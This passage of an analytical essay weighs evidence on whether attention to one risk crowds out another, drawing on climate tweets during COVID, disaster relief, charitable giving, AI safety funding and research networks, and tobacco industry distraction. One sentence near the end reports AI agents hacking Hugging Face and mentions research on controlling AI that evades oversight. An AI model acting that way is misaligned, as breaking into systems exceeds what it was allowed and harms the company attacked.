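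A shortage of space can't explain this fall. Twitter doesn't have limited space, as a newspaper does, and if "covid" had taken its 1.5 percent evenly from every other subject, "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.143 percent. Many tweets about the pandemic never used the word "covid", but even if the pandemic had taken up a fifth of all tweets, an even loss would have reduced the climate's share by only a fifth. Perhaps the people who used to post about the climate were especially likely to switch to the virus. Lockdown also stopped the marches they had been posting about.

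In a larger analysis, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh examined nearly 19 million tweets from around the world over three years. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports about 8 million tweets mentioning climate change in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. The annual total fell by a third between 2019 and 2021, even though Twitter had more users and there was more climate news in 2021.

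Annual totals can't show that the pandemic was responsible, so Smirnov and Hsieh also looked at whether tweets about the climate dropped on days when the pandemic was worse, after allowing for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. Dunaief, who interviewed Smirnov for the newspaper column *D. None of the Above*, reports about 40 fewer such tweets a day for every thousand new American cases, and about 3,300 fewer for every thousand deaths.

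A rough check suggests that this explains only part of the fall. The United States recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. At 3,300 fewer tweets per thousand deaths, that accounts for about 1.2 million tweets, or half of the year's drop of 2.4 million. Some of the rest may be due to the choice of 2019 as the starting point, since the mass school strikes that year gave people more reason than usual to tweet about the climate.

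Smirnov and Hsieh also claim to have found a fall in worry. When cases and deaths rose, climate tweets contained less fear and anger. A follow-up study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), scored emotion in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 using three standard word lists, and again found less fear and anxiety during surges of the virus. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. The follow-up acknowledges that surveys mostly support the view that only attention fell.

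Tweets about the climate can become less fearful on average without anyone becoming less afraid. Suppose ten frightened students and ten unemotional officials post about the climate every day. If the students start posting about the pandemic instead, the average climate tweet becomes much less fearful, even though nobody's feelings about the climate have changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time or ask their owners how they felt, as the surveys did.

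The fall was even steeper on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on the site between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change dropped by 80 percent as the virus spread in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly in the autumn during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

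The timing of that recovery weakens the case for helping Y by silencing talk about X. Attention returned to the climate in the autumn of 2020 because of dramatic fires, although the pandemic was far from over, and it fell again when the fires ended. An editor or campaigner who wants more attention for a present harm may therefore gain more from finding a strong story about it than from persuading people to stop discussing something else.

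### Why worry can hold steady while attention falls

Attention takes time, so someone who spends the evening reading about vaccines can't spend it reading about glaciers. The kind of worry surveys record is closer to a standing opinion. A man may be very worried about his mother's health and still not think about it for most of a busy working day. If asked, he will truthfully say he is worried.

Part of the reason is that a survey about the climate makes people think about the climate while they answer, so it measures how they feel when reminded of it. Tweets show what they bring up without a reminder. The two measures are useful for different purposes. A referendum reminds people of the subject, as a survey does, but a legislator who waits to hear what voters want may hear nothing about a problem that most of them would call serious if asked.

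Smirnov made a similar point in his interview with Dunaief. Without a focus on climate change, he said, "there is less urgency and less pressure on politicians to do something about it." Although climate change is part of his work, he had noticed his own attention shift away from it in April 2020, when he was wondering where his family would find food.

The distraction claim is therefore more plausible about attention than about worry. A newspaper reader who hears a lot about superintelligence will probably still disapprove of surveillance, but she may write fewer letters about it. Search and news data on AI risk are a poor guide to what people fear for the same reason, because they measure attention rather than worry.

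None of these studies shows how long worry lasts without attention. Evensen and colleagues' two surveys were fourteen months apart, and climate change had been in the news for decades beforehand. If people heard nothing about it for ten years, they might well stop worrying.

### Recessions and wars

Crises that hit people's incomes may have a stronger effect. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Weber and by their co-author Lorraine Whitmarsh, which found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change. People expressed this partly as doubt about whether it was real or severe.

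If people have a limited capacity for worry, a new concern should leave them with less energy for the climate, but it gives them no particular reason to doubt the science. A person who has lost his job, however, has a motive to doubt a problem whose remedies would raise his fuel bill. On that reading, the recession increased doubt by making the remedies harder to afford. Inflation could do the same, and a survey that measured only concern would not show whether it fell because of the cost of the remedies or because other worries displaced it.

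There is less evidence about war. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, cites work showing that climate worry decreases during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed overall. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, treat the invasion of Ukraine as an unusual opportunity to study the question, because Ukrainians already knew about climate change when the war began. They say war differs from climate change in how immediate, tangible and personally significant it is.

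Those differences also limit what we can infer about ordinary life from a wartime survey. People listening for missiles may be too preoccupied to worry about the climate, but it wouldn't follow that people reading the news in peacetime have to choose between two worries.

### Whether a lack of news coverage changes what governments do

A fall in attention matters most if it changes what governments do. Comparing problems that get a lot of news coverage with problems that get little is a misleading way to test whether it does. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people will get more coverage and more aid than one that kills ten, but it might have received just as much aid without any coverage.

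Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found a way around this. They checked whether each of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 happened at the same time as another big story, such as the Olympic Games. The Games take up space in the news but don't make an earthquake any more or less deadly. If disasters during the Olympics are otherwise like those at other times but get less American relief, their size can't be the reason.

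They did find that relief depended on what else was in the news. They argue that the only plausible explanation is that news coverage drives relief decisions, and that other news displaces coverage of the disasters.

Some invented figures show how the method turns this pattern into an estimate:

| | Disasters outside the Games | Disasters during the Games |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reach the news | 20% | 10% |
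| Share that receive relief | 30% | 25% |

The Olympics kept ten in every hundred disasters out of the news and five in every hundred from getting relief. If the lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, news coverage raises a disaster's chance of relief by 5 ÷ 10, or 50 percentage points. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. The instrument here is the Olympics, an outside event that changes coverage without changing the need for help.

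The estimate applies only to disasters whose coverage depends on how busy the news is. It doesn't measure how much coverage helps after an earthquake that destroys a capital city, which would be reported even during the Olympics, or after a minor flood, which would go unreported even in the quietest week of the year.

It also assumes that the Games affect relief only through the news. That would be false if the officials who approve relief were distracted by watching the Games, or were on holiday, since the Summer Olympics usually fall in July or August. Comparing the same weeks in years without an Olympics would account for the holidays. Distraction by the Games is harder to rule out, but looking at other big news stories can help, because not all of them involve sport.

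This is better evidence of harm from competing news than anything in the COVID-19 studies, because it shows an effect on government action. But it gives little support to people who single out speculative dangers as the distraction, since any large story can take up space in the news. The Olympics aren't a danger, and watching them doesn't make people less worried about floods. Scott Alexander's example of telling people to worry less about sports is close to the truth for disaster relief.

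Disaster relief is also unusually sensitive to timing. Officials have to decide within days or weeks, so another story that dominates the news for two weeks can last for the whole period in which coverage of the disaster would have helped. A law on surveillance may take years to pass, so its supporters can wait until there is less competing news.

A politician could exploit the same shortage of space by starting a loud argument on the day a damaging report comes out. This effect would be harder to measure than that of the Olympics, because the politician chooses the timing. If coverage of the report then fades, the tactic may have worked, or the story may have already peaked and would have faded anyway.

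In the data on Sisco and colleagues' poster, heavier news coverage of COVID-19 went with less coverage of climate change and terrorism, but more coverage of the economy and unemployment. Journalists were writing about job losses caused by the virus. Whether a new subject reduces coverage of an old one thus depends partly on whether reporters can connect the two.

### Why legislatures handle few issues at once

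A parliament's main chamber can debate only one bill at a time, and a minister has only so many working hours. Time spent on one subject can't be spent on another. These limits are easy to observe, unlike any limit on how much a person can worry.

Even so, a fixed timetable doesn't imply that any particular Y loses much to X. Suppose a parliament has 1,000 hours for debate in a year and a new issue takes 100 of them. The other subjects together lose 100 hours. If they lose in proportion to what they had, a subject that used to get 50 hours now gets 45. It has lost 5 of the 100 hours, a crowd-out rate of 5 percent, and the other 95 come from farming, schools, defence and everything else. To show that X did serious damage to Y, someone would need evidence that the two were competing for the same slot, for example because the same committee deals with both or the same minister has to introduce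 both bills.

Legislatures also get around the limit by delegating. Committees can meet at the same time, and food inspectors keep visiting restaurants while the cabinet is occupied with a war. The people short of time are the few at the top who can start something new or settle a dispute between departments. Work on a present harm that already has a law, a budget and an agency is therefore fairly safe when concern suddenly shifts to something else. Work on a harm that still needs a new law is more exposed, because its supporters must compete for those few people's time.

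## Donations, research funding and staff

Unlike the hours in a parliament's day, total charitable giving can grow, because households can spend less on themselves and give more. A new cause therefore takes money from older ones only if people would otherwise have given that money away.

Deryugina and Marx (2021), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, tested this using American tornadoes. They had some reason to expect a fixed supply. Many people budget separately for rent, holidays and charity, so a new appeal might only change how they divide their charity budget. They also note that Americans' donations have stayed at a fairly constant share of income, and that many laboratory experiments find that a chance to give to one charity reduces giving to others. But participants in these experiments usually divide a sum the experimenter has just given them, so the design itself may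 cause the reduction.

### Giving after deadly tornadoes

Nobody can predict where a tornado will strike, so a rise in donations after one would probably not have happened otherwise. Between 2002 and 2017, 327 tornadoes in the United States killed at least one person. On average, each killed four people and destroyed over $50 million of property. Deryugina and Marx compared these events with the donations that taxpayers in each ZIP code deducted from their taxable income. They focused on people in the same state who lived more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, because people nearer to it may have lost income or may help in person instead of giving money.

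Each additional death raised total donations by about $2.21 million. The standard error was $1.09 million, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about $0.1 million and $4.3 million. The total would not have changed if people had only moved money between charities.

Total giving can rise even when other causes lose donations. If tornado relief gained $4 million per death and other causes lost $1.8 million, the total would rise by $2.2 million despite a crowd-out rate of 45 percent. Deryugina and Marx therefore also looked at what charities reported receiving. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado gained about $740,000 per death, and those in the places where donors were giving more showed no significant loss. An earlier version of their paper ruled out a loss of more than 16 cents per extra dollar, but it also estimated less extra giving, just over $1 million per death. Neither result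 covers charities in other states, so a national cancer charity could have lost donations undetected.

The tax records also omit most households. Only about 30 percent itemised their deductions, although these households gave about 84 percent of the money that individuals donated. Poorer households may be less able to increase their giving.

### Disaster appeals and the timing of gifts

Annual tax data can't show whether a donor gave early to one charity and cut back later in the year. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), in *Lift and Shift*, used British records detailed enough to show this. The 2017 version by Scharf and colleagues follows 107,559 people with accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation, which holds money that donors have set aside for charity. Over five years they made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities, and the records give the date, amount and recipient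 of each.

During that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals for overseas disasters. Scharf and colleagues compared donations in the 20 weeks after each launch with donations at other times, adjusting for the season, the day of the week and public holidays.

| Weeks after launch | Appeal charities | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
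| First five | 381% above normal | 10% above normal |
| Next five | 54% above | Below normal |
| Next five | 12% above | Close to normal |
| Last five | Normal | Normal |
| All 20 | 71% above | No reliable change |

Other charities received more in the first five weeks and less in the next five, so researchers who measured only one of these periods would have found that the appeals either helped or harmed them. Over the full 20 weeks the two effects roughly cancelled out, and total giving rose by almost 7 percent.

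If the appeals had taken all their extra money from other charities, donations to those charities would have fallen by 4.5 percent. The estimated fall was 0.8 percent, which implies that about 18 percent of the extra money came from other charities, but a fall that small could easily be due to chance. Scharf and colleagues could rule out complete displacement but not a small loss. Results also differed between causes, with health charities receiving about 5 percent less over the period.

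When the appeals faded, donations to the aid charities returned to normal, but donations to other charities did not rise above normal to compensate. Most of the money people stopped giving to disaster relief therefore seems to have gone back into their own spending or savings, or to have stayed in their accounts. This suggests that persuading donors to lose interest in X may do little to help Y. Asking for money for Y looks more promising. Scharf and colleagues found that donations rose after the appeals, not after the disasters. Two annual telethons also increased donations to the charities that ran them, and other charities received more in the first weeks with no clear fall later.

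Scharf and colleagues show that people who give to disaster relief don't necessarily value other charities more as a result. In their model, donors give for the satisfaction it brings, which economists call a warm glow, and an appeal increases the satisfaction per pound. Donors then give more in total, and a larger share goes to the appeal. Other charities lose money only if donors' willingness to swap one source of warm glow for another (the elasticity of substitution) exceeds the response of their total demand for warm glow to its price.

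Suppose a woman gives £10 a year to disaster relief and £90 to other charities. After an appeal, she gives £20 to disaster relief and still gives £90 to the others. A chart of shares would make the appeal look harmful, because the other charities' share of her giving has fallen from 90 percent to about 82, even though they have lost no money.

Both studies concern sudden disasters that were already killing people, and both mostly cover people who give a lot. A speculative danger might affect other donations differently, because it usually needs years of support instead of one gift during an emergency. The studies show that an increase in giving to one cause is not, on its own, evidence that another cause lost donations.

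### When the budget is fixed

A donor can give more by spending less on herself, but the director of a public agency usually has to work within a fixed annual budget. If a disability agency divides its budget between research into cures and support such as home carers and wheelchairs, each extra pound for research means a pound less for support.

Alexander described this choice in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* Anyone who wants less research and more support knows whom to persuade. Since the recovery rate is close to one, the argument depends almost entirely on whether the next pound does more good in research or support.

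That comparison can still be hard. Support helps people now, and the director can see whether it is working. Research may produce nothing, but a cure could help people for generations and reduce the need for support. Some disability activists find the idea of curing disabilities offensive. Alexander suggests that this makes it easy for them to call for an end to the research, because they don't think anyone would lose by it. A director who thinks the research is valuable will disagree, so the activists will first have to change her mind about its value.

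Alexander applies the same reasoning to Acemoglu. People who fund work on unemployment already care about it, so persuading them to move money from job loss due to disability to job loss due to AI might be easier than winning over people who fear extinction. But campaigners rarely attack a related cause so openly. People may therefore be most reluctant to make the redirection arguments that are most likely to move money.

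### A funder that chooses between causes

Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds causes as different as malaria and AI safety. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in each of its funds. The same rule gave the best split between flu and the next pandemic.

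In 2025 the organisation more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million to $157 million. According to the letter, more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier, and researchers had useful questions to work on but mainly lacked money and people. The organisation increased the budget because it thought an extra dollar could achieve more, not simply because it thought the danger was large.

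Other causes did not have to shrink to pay for this. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than half as much again as in 2024, so its total grew by at least $330 million. In a later post, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation gives figures for two areas:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
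| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In 2025 these areas grew by a combined $218 million. If the letter and the post count money the same way, at least $110 million of that growth went to other causes. The post says that giving to global health and farm animal welfare is also growing significantly in 2026. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, reports that Coefficient Giving has increased its support and set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year.

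Crowd-out can happen even when every budget grows. Without the extra $111 million for technical AI safety, the malaria budget might have grown even faster. The chief executive acknowledges that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Measuring crowd-out would require knowing what each fund would have received if AI safety funding had not grown, which can't be worked out from year-on-year budget changes.

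The total was also less fixed than a disability agency's budget would be. Coefficient Giving's largest donor wanted to give more, and the organisation expected the AI boom to create new philanthropists. If some of them give to malaria charities as well as AI safety, a growing AI industry could increase the money available for problems unrelated to AI.

### Where money for AI safety would go instead

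In 2021 Alexander expected that if the Long-Term Future Fund spent less on AI safety, it would spend the money on other existential risks rather than on present harms from AI. He also doubted that Elon Musk, another funder, would redirect his money to present harms, and joked that Musk would build a tunnel through the moon instead.

The most direct test would be to see where a major funder spent its money after giving up on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has instead increased its funding, committing $352 million to AI safety and related work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its choices can therefore show which causes it considers alternatives, but not what it would do if it lost interest in AI.

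Those choices partly support Alexander's argument. One person leads the organisation's grants for both AI safety and biosecurity, and both budgets have grown quickly. If the case for AI safety weakened, biosecurity would be an obvious place for that team to send the money. The other growing causes the post mentions are global health and farm animal welfare, not biased software or unemployment.

However, Acemoglu's list of alternatives looks too short for Coefficient Giving. Under the funder's own rule, money moved out of AI safety should go wherever it does the most good, which might be malaria prevention. Some money could therefore realistically move from speculative to present harms, but probably not to the ones Acemoglu has in mind. A critic who wants Coefficient Giving to spend more on people harmed by AI would have to argue that this does more good than preventing either malaria or pandemics.

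Funding for speculative and present AI harms also overlaps. Coefficient Giving has awarded $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Epoch is adding work on the economics of AI. That work could help people worried about jobs, even though its funder's AI programme is mainly about catastrophe.

One funder's behavior during a period of rapid growth is weak evidence of how others would behave. The Long-Term Future Fund has a narrower purpose, and Musk's interests are hard to predict. The best way to check a claim that money would reach Y is to find out what else that funder pays for.

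Staff time can also limit the work more than money does. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is now the main limit on its impact. If it closed its AI programme, it could move the money to malaria immediately, but its AI safety specialists would take time to become good judges of malaria projects.

### Whether researchers would work on something else

The study of how an AI system might escape human control is usually called AI safety. Researchers who study bias, surveillance and accountability mostly belong to AI ethics. If safety research takes people away from ethics research, we would expect many researchers to be able to work in either field and some to move between them.

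Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then classified each paper by its keywords. About 45 percent used only safety terms, 46 percent used only ethics terms, and 9 percent used both. To map collaborations, they linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

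They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. Of safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5 percent were with other safety researchers, and of ethics researchers' collaborations, 68.2 percent were with other ethics researchers. These figures imply that about 50 percent of collaborations would have been within one field if people had chosen partners regardless of field, so the separation is real and fairly large.

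The divide may also be smaller than 83 percent suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 percent had used terms from both fields. The three percentages are exactly consistent with a network of only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left these mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned them to one side. If so, the 83 percent figure describes a divide between specialists and gives little information about the half of the authors who used terms from both fields.

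Roytburg and Miller's other measures show a weaker separation. A safety researcher can reach 16.9 percent of ethics researchers within five co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled at random. They also stress that a few people hold the fields together, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the two fields, but the figure is still 53 percent with shuffled labels. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people, so this is only weak evidence of a special problem between safety and ethics.

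Co-authorship can't show whether researchers read one another's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined this in 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By this measure, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

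The "disengaged" score doesn't separate papers that deliberately ignore the other field from papers that had no reason to mention it, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the term partly as deliberate disregard. A paper on how a robot explores a room safely, for example, may not need to discuss fair lending. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, which makes the final agreement figure less independent.

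Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, rejected the other field's view outright. The distraction argument is therefore much less prominent in research papers than in newspapers.

#### What separation implies

If few people work in both fields, cutting safety research would probably move few researchers into ethics. An expert in training algorithms might instead join a company that builds AI products, where her skills are more useful and the pay is higher. The crowd-out rate for established researchers' time is therefore probably low, although neither study followed people who changed fields.

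The network data make it less likely that safety takes researchers from ethics, but they don't show whether it takes new students or grants. A student who hasn't chosen a thesis topic can choose either field, and a generous scholarship in one may decide it. Fields that share no researchers can still compete for the same money.

The separation between the two fields also weakens a common reply to redirection arguments, that work on X helps with Y. Both fields study why AI systems make the decisions they do, whether benchmarks are reliable, and how systems fail when conditions change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who ignore the other field may reinvent its methods. A fifth of the disengaged papers addressed making systems robust against attack, but none of the 59 papers they classified as bridging the two fields did. If people who investigate biased software rarely use safety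 researchers' tools, they lose little when safety research shrinks.

But the shared benefit could grow without anyone abandoning X. Roytburg and Miller suggest auditing AI systems for bias with the methods safety researchers use to examine a system's inner workings. They also suggest using ethics researchers' methods of consulting the public to decide which human values an AI system should follow. A few joint projects that made existing safety research useful to people harmed by AI now might help them more than closing the research and hoping the staff changed fields.

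Methods developed to study a speculative harm can also become useful when that harm starts to happen. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, has long studied how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade that control. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how they did it.

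## Past redirections judged by their results

An old redirection argument needs separate judgements of whether it made sense given what people knew and how things turned out. A woman who cancels her home insurance to pay for a holiday hasn't reasoned well just because her house doesn't burn down. It also helps to ask what was scarce and whether anyone moved effort from X to Y.

### Flu and the new coronavirus

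*Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You*, a KFF Health News article from late January 2020, was about influenza. Flu had killed about 6,600 Americans that winter, and it killed up to 61,000 in a bad year. The new coronavirus had caused just over 800 known illnesses and 26 deaths, with two known cases in the United States. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine, told the reporter that the virus would be "a blip on the horizon in comparison" and that "the risk is trivial".

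The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reprinted the article on 29 January. Mother Jones (2020) published a similar one the same day, when the count had reached about 6,000 infections and more than 100 deaths. Its editors later changed the headline and added a note that the world's understanding of the virus had changed considerably. On 13 February, *Flu kills 12,000 in 4 months. Is coronavirus panic overblown?* (Johnson, 2020) put the coronavirus death toll at more than 1,300.

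Coronavirus deaths rose about fiftyfold in three weeks, though better reporting may explain some of the increase. Over the same weeks, American flu deaths less than doubled, from about 6,600 to at least 12,000.

Last year's flu deaths are a fair guide to next year's because the conditions behind them stay roughly the same. Many people have some immunity, and there is a vaccine. When nobody is immune to a new virus, the outbreak grows in proportion to the number of people infected, so the toll so far is a very poor guide to the eventual toll. KFF Health News reported that each patient seemed to be infecting about two others, and that British researchers thought 4,000 people had caught the virus. If each round of infection doubles the number of new cases, 4,000 becomes about 4 million after ten rounds and 131 million after fifteen. The eventual toll depends on how fast the outbreak is growing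 and what might stop it.

Outbreaks often stop before they become pandemics. SARS, caused by a related virus, spread at least as easily as the new coronavirus, with each patient infecting two to four others, but it ended in 2003 after about 8,000 cases and 774 deaths. MERS, caused by another relative, had produced only two known cases in the United States. In January 2020 it was reasonable to hope that the new virus would also be contained.

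The article's figures still allowed a rough estimate of the danger. Twenty-six deaths among 4,000 infections is 0.65 percent. That could be too low, since some of the 4,000 would die later, or too high if the researchers had missed many mild cases. If the virus infected a third of Americans, about 715,000 would die at that rate. A one-in-twelve chance of such a pandemic would mean about as many expected deaths as a bad flu season. Someone who remembered SARS and MERS might have put the chance lower, but the danger was "trivial" only if the chance was far lower, and Schaffner gave little reason to think it was. He said that the United States had "dodged a bullet" with SARS, which suggests that luck had played a part.

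The article's readers hardly had to choose between the two precautions, since a flu shot takes a few minutes and uses nothing that anyone needed to prepare for the coronavirus. Fewer than half of American adults had been vaccinated the previous season, so telling them to get the shot was good advice, and it would have been just as good without the claim that the coronavirus was a trivial danger. We don't know whether the articles changed what anyone did. Readers could do little about the coronavirus in January anyway, though an official who agreed with Schaffner might have put off ordering masks and tests.

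The United States recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, nearly six times the toll of a bad flu year. The following winter it had almost no flu season, because the distancing and masks used against COVID-19 (X) also protected people from flu (Y).

### Disinfecting surfaces

Later in the same pandemic, scientists urged people to spend less on disinfecting surfaces and more on masks and ventilation. This time the advice was largely sound, although it would have been a guess in March 2020. Some hospital infections spread on bed rails and stethoscopes, and a laboratory study that month found the coronavirus could survive on plastic and steel for days. By May, the World Health Organization and many governments were recommending disinfection of frequently touched surfaces in shops and schools and on buses.

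The evidence that surfaces were a major source of COVID infection soon looked weak. Scientific American's *Why Are We Still Deep-Cleaning Surfaces for COVID?*, first published by Nature in January 2021, reports that the microbiologist Emanuel Goldman reviewed the research and concluded in July 2020 that surfaces posed relatively little risk. He said the laboratory studies had started with far more virus than anyone would encounter in real life. Researchers had also found the virus's genetic material almost everywhere they swabbed, but Goldman compared this to finding the virus's corpse. An Israeli team found such traces in half of its samples from two hospitals, but none of the samples could infect cells.

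Two further findings helped to show how much cleaning achieved:

- Researchers who swabbed surfaces around a Massachusetts town estimated that touching a contaminated one carried a risk of infection below 5 in 10,000, lower than estimates for breathing in the virus.
- A comparison of governments' early measures around the world ranked cleaning shared surfaces among the least effective.

A 1987 experiment in Wisconsin shows how researchers can separate infection through the air from infection by touch. Healthy volunteers played cards with people who had colds. Some of the healthy players wore restraints that stopped them touching their faces, and half of them caught the cold, about the same proportion as among those without restraints. Other volunteers played in a separate room with cards and chips that sick people had coughed on, and rubbed their eyes and noses during the game. None of them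 became infected. The experiment involved a different virus, and nobody could ethically repeat it with one that kills people.

Joseph Allen of Harvard and his co-authors went slightly too far in a December 2020 newspaper article. They wrote that there was not "a single documented case" of transmission from surfaces, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Op-ed*. The Nature report mentions one possible case, in which a man in China blew his nose into his hand and pressed a lift button, and a neighbour pressed it next and then used a toothpick. Without the genetic sequences of both infections, nobody could rule out another source. Even if the case was genuine, finding only one in hundreds of studies supports Allen's advice.

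Unlike the readers of the flu articles, building managers had to choose between cleaning and ventilation, because the money and staff time for both often came out of the same budget. Global sales of surface disinfectant rose by more than 30 percent in 2020, to $4.5 billion. New York's transport authority spent $484 million on its pandemic response, which included cleaning and other measures. The engineer Linsey Marr argued that excessive cleaning used up limited time and resources that would do more good if they went toward improving the air. She still supported handwashing, and she thought wiping surfaces could be helpful once the air had been dealt with.

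Simple advice can also draw effort away from other precautions. Britain's slogan was "Hands, face, space", in that order. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that many people could manage only one of the three, so they sanitised their hands and then wore their masks below their noses. This is one person's impression, but an easy precaution could plausibly make people feel they have done enough.

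Effort shifted slowly from surfaces to the air. The American health authorities said in May 2020 that surfaces were not thought to be the main way the virus spread, and MPR News' *Still disinfecting surfaces?* (2020) gave the public similar advice that December. In January 2022, a writer for UnHerd was still finding disinfectant on every café table. Cleaning is easier than improving ventilation, especially in winter, and three quarters of New York passengers said it made them feel safer. Marr noticed that officials were also reluctant to tell people to stop a precaution when they couldn't prove it was useless. But caution was also a reason to act on the air, where the evidence of danger was much stronger.

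Nobody measured how much money moved from disinfectant to ventilation, so nobody knows how many infections the advice prevented. The advice was still well reasoned, because both sides wanted to stop the same disease, which meant the two precautions could be compared by their results, and its supporters had evidence that disinfecting achieved little.

### Tobacco and other causes of disease

In the flu and cleaning cases, the people giving the advice wanted the public to be healthier, whereas the tobacco companies used redirection to protect a product they had good reason to think was deadly. Their chief executives agreed in December 1953 to call for more research, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, one aim was to amplify sceptics of the link between smoking and disease.

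Some of what the tobacco industry did was clearly one-sided. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the industry promoted independent studies that suited it and published its own only when the results were favourable. But the committee also publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who often testified that asbestos, not smoking, had caused patients' lung disease. Asbestos does cause lung cancer. The industry also promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and early marriage.

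In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) use the title phrase to mean funding or publicising research that may be accurate and well done, to draw attention away from the harm a product causes. They give the example of Coca-Cola, which paid for research on exercise and obesity while evidence was growing that sugary drinks cause weight gain. Exercise is good for people, so it isn't obvious how learning more about it could mislead anyone.

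#### How a true finding can mislead

O'Connor and Freeborn answer with a model of someone who reasons perfectly. She considers two claims, that sugary drinks cause obesity and that inactivity does. She initially gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and treats them as independent, so the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The third column below, from the 2024 preprint of *Industrial Distraction*, shows how likely she thinks a rise in obesity would be in each case.

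| What causes obesity | Starting probability | Chance that obesity rises | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Drinks only | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| Inactivity only | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

1. She learns that obesity has risen. The last column adds up to 0.656, and the two rows in which drinks are a cause make up 0.504 of that. Her belief that drinks are to blame rises from 0.6 to 0.504 ÷ 0.656, or 0.77.
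2. Coca-Cola shows her sound research proving that inactivity causes obesity. This eliminates the second and fourth rows.
3. The remaining rows add up to 0.344, of which drinks are a cause in 0.216. Her belief that drinks are to blame falls to 0.63.

She has made no mistake, and nobody has lied to her. Inactivity explains away the rise in obesity, just as indigestion explained away the chest pain, so the rise is now very weak evidence that drinks are to blame.

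The effect depends on the figures in the third column, where either cause is almost enough by itself. It largely disappears if the causes multiply each other's effects, as asbestos and smoking nearly do. In a 1979 study of American insulation workers, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman found that asbestos alone made death from lung cancer about 5 times as likely, smoking alone 11 times and the two together 53 times. Later studies have mostly found a weaker combined effect. By the 1979 figures, about nine in ten of the lung cancer deaths among workers exposed to both would not have happened without smoking, so proof that a patient had worked with asbestos was a poor defence of cigarettes.

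Direct evidence about X also protects people from distraction. Suppose the woman in the model reads a study of sugary drinks whose results would be ten times as likely if drinks cause obesity as if they don't. Her belief would rise to 0.97 if she had never seen Coca-Cola's research on inactivity and to 0.94 if she had, so that research would make almost no difference. Distraction works best on people who haven't seen the main evidence about X, which is why a company benefits from flooding the public with studies of other things.

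That qualifies the lesson of the stolen stationery, that a speaker's motive doesn't matter once others can check his argument. Someone may check every study a tobacco company publicises, find them all correct, and still be misled, because the company chose which ones to publicise. Its motive is therefore a reason to look for the studies it left out.

Who funded the research doesn't show which cause is real, either. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research linking fat to heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking sugar to it. Historians cited by O'Connor and Freeborn found that the sugar industry had paid mainstream scientists who did good work.

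The model has two variants. In the first, a company promotes a supposed remedy, as tobacco firms did with filters. This usually requires false claims, because a remedy that worked would leave no harm to hide. In the second, the company's allies point to a side effect of the policy it opposes. O'Connor and Freeborn give the example of American politicians with oil and gas backing who stress the harm that wind turbines do to birds. That harm can be real, but fossil fuels do birds more harm.

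#### Hepatitis in Beijing

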